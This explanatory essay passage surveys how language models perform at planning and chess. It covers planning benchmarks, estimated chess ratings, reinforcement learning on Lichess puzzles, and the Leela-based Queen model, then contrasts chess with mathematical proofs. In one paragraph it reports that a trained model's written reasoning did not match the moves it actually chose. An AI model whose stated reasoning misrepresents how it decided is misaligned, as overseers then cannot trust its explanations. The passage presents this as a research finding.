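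*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) tested models on harder problems, based on the latest international competition for planning programs. All 360 problems were new, so no model could have seen the answers in training, and a separate program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-5 did about as well as the planners. GPT-3.5 solved none. Disguising the names still lowered the models' scores, but Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the best planners.

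Conventional planners are search programs, so a language model that writes out its reasoning can now match general-purpose search on problems of this kind. But the model may search differently or examine fewer states. A planner has little specialised knowledge because it has to work on any problem in the formal language, and the model may make up for a smaller search by recognising the kind of problem.

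### Chess between language models

Chess sets a higher standard, because its best search programs come from decades of work on a single game. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a chess exhibition for general language models held by the data-science site Kaggle. But *Reasoning Through Chess* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports that leading reasoning models often made illegal moves or simple blunders in the exhibition.

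The models had improved considerably by October 2026. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* estimated these ratings from games against engines, with the models at high reasoning effort:

| Player | Rating on the Lichess scale |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Median FIDE master, two titles lower | 2470 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 |

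Each model played only 32 games, partly because a single game with GPT-5.6-Sol often cost more than $15. With so few games, luck alone could move a rating by 100 points or more, so the order of the first two models is uncertain. But the models are clearly well below master level, and much further below the engines.

### Reinforcement learning on chess

Chess seems well suited to the method that worked for R1-Zero, since an engine can score every move. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, applied the method to three models with three to eight billion parameters, using 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. One version rewarded only the best move, while another set the reward to the chance of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues.

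The graded rewards generally worked better, and models trained with them also did better than models trained to name the best move without reasoning. But they all levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, compared with 66.5% for chess networks rated 1800. The researchers also tried training two of the models on 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning before reinforcement learning. These models reasoned more thoroughly but solved no more puzzles.

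Hwang and colleagues blame a lack of basic chess knowledge. They gave the original models a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting board, and no model got any board right. The test is strict, since one misplaced piece makes the whole answer wrong, but a written search depends on tracking the board accurately. The models also performed at about chance level or worse when choosing the better of two moves. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good reasoning that a model already produces sometimes, and these models seldom produced any.

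Dionisopoulos and colleagues therefore taught a model chess before starting reinforcement learning. They compared several kinds of training examples on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two most effective kinds taught the model to name the best move immediately, or to write out the best line for four to six plies and end with an evaluation. Written examples of alpha-beta search, with branches and pruned moves, worked less well than ordinary answers selected from another model's output. The researchers suggest that the search examples contained too many stock phrases and too few informative moves. The best final model outperformed OpenAI's much larger open model gpt-oss-120b on several of their chess tests.

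The two best lessons produced models of similar strength that reasoned differently. After reinforcement learning, the model that had learned to name moves immediately wrote reasoning that did not match the move it chose. Its move presumably came mostly from the immediate judgement it had learned first, with little influence from the written analysis. The model that had learned whole lines wrote reasoning that agreed with its moves, and its training was more stable. A chain of thought that lists and compares alternatives therefore does not by itself show that a model chose its move by search.

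Dionisopoulos and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved the overall quality of the moves and reduced false statements about the board. This supports Hwang and colleagues' explanation. However, the two studies used different tests, so comparing their scores cannot establish how much the extra lessons raised the level at which performance plateaued.

### Queen, a language model with Leela inside

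*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* introduces Queen, a Princeton University model that avoids the problem of missing chess knowledge. BT5, one of Leela's networks, processes the board position, and a small language model uses the internal values from each of BT5's layers while writing. Queen analyses the position in words before giving its move, covering an average of 30 plies across all the lines it discusses.

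The researchers first trained the connection between the two networks with questions about the board, such as which squares a knight can reach after a given series of moves. They then showed Queen about 8,400 analyses by GPT-5.6-Sol, which brought it to a rating of 1782. After that, it improved in rounds:

1. Queen names three promising moves in a position.
2. It analyses separately the three positions that these moves lead to.
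3. Another language model merges the three analyses into one analysis of the original position.
4. The researchers discard the result if Stockfish judges its main line to be worse than Queen's original one.
5. Queen trains on the merged analyses that remain.

This resembles AlphaZero's training, but in words. Seven rounds raised its rating to 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster.

How much of this strength comes from Leela is disputed. Before the seven rounds, replacing the Leela network with a text description of the board lowered the rating from 1782 to 514, which is the rating the researchers' method gives to a player who loses all 32 games. A version that kept Leela but skipped the questions about the board also received 514, so both parts were evidently essential at the start. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) subtracts 514 from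 2697 and concludes that the engine network is worth 2,183 points. But 2697 is the rating after the seven rounds, and nobody has tested how strong a version without Leela would be by then.

Novaknown's point that the Leela network alone has a rating of 2987 in the same study is better supported. Queen's written analysis has therefore not yet improved on the Leela judgement it draws on. The researchers point out that Queen often disagrees with Leela, choosing a different move in 53.8% of a set of test positions. But they had picked positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, where choosing a different move makes little difference.

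A comparison on 1,000 puzzles helps separate choosing a move from following it up. In the table, a mistake is a move that lowers the expected score by at least ten percentage points.

| Model | First move without a mistake | Whole line without a mistake | Share of good first moves with a good line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 91.6% | 68.8% | 75% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 79% |
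| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 67% |

Queen's main advantage is finding the first move, where Leela's judgement helps most. After a good first move, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol complete the line correctly slightly more often than Queen, although the lines may differ in length. This suggests that general reasoning models can work out tactical lines fairly well but are weaker at deciding which line to examine.

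### Proofs and chess

General models still play chess below master level, but OpenAI's October release and the Claude proof that followed in November settled famous problems in mathematics. Each proof is a long argument whose later steps depend on earlier ones, which is strong evidence that written reasoning can go far beyond the five to seven steps that models manage without it. The proofs provide no evidence about search within a single forward pass, and they do not show which approaches failed before one succeeded.

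Part of the contrast comes from how people measure success. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, however many attempts fail first, and a proof checker can confirm it. A chess player cannot take a move back. On 1,000 ordinary positions from human games, Gemini-3.1-Pro's first choice avoided mistakes 89.0% of the time and Queen's 97.1%. If mistakes were independent, Gemini would play about 1% of 40-move games without a mistake, and Queen about 31%. The models with published chess ratings may also be weaker than the models that wrote the proofs.

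Developers have put far more effort into mathematics and programming than into chess. Dionisopoulos and colleagues note that chess data is abundant but that developers rarely emphasise it in training. Stockfish checks moves as readily as a program checks sums, so the reason cannot be the lack of a reliable way to check moves. Queen, which uses a language model of only three billion parameters, rose 915 points in seven rounds. This suggests that more training on chess could improve other models considerably, so their current ratings are poor evidence of a limit in the architecture.

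Keeping track of what is true is also harder in chess than in a mathematical proof. A proved lemma remains true, and the model can reread it. A chess move changes the board, so a statement that was correct three plies ago, such as "the rook guards h4", may now be false. To compare two lines, the model has to track two changing boards without confusing them. It can write out each new board, but this uses tokens and adds opportunities for error.

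Perhaps the most important difference is how much a single written step can cover. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, which would take about 330,000 tokens to list. The models Lawsen tested described them all in a program of fewer than 5,000 tokens, because one rule generates every move. Abstraction helps even more in mathematical proofs, where a short argument by induction can cover infinitely many cases.

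Chess offers some similar shortcuts, such as recognising a fortress. But in a sharp position, moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning sacrifice into a losing one, and often nobody knows a general argument that would establish whether the sacrifice works. The player then has to work through the lines, and Stockfish can examine millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write a few words.
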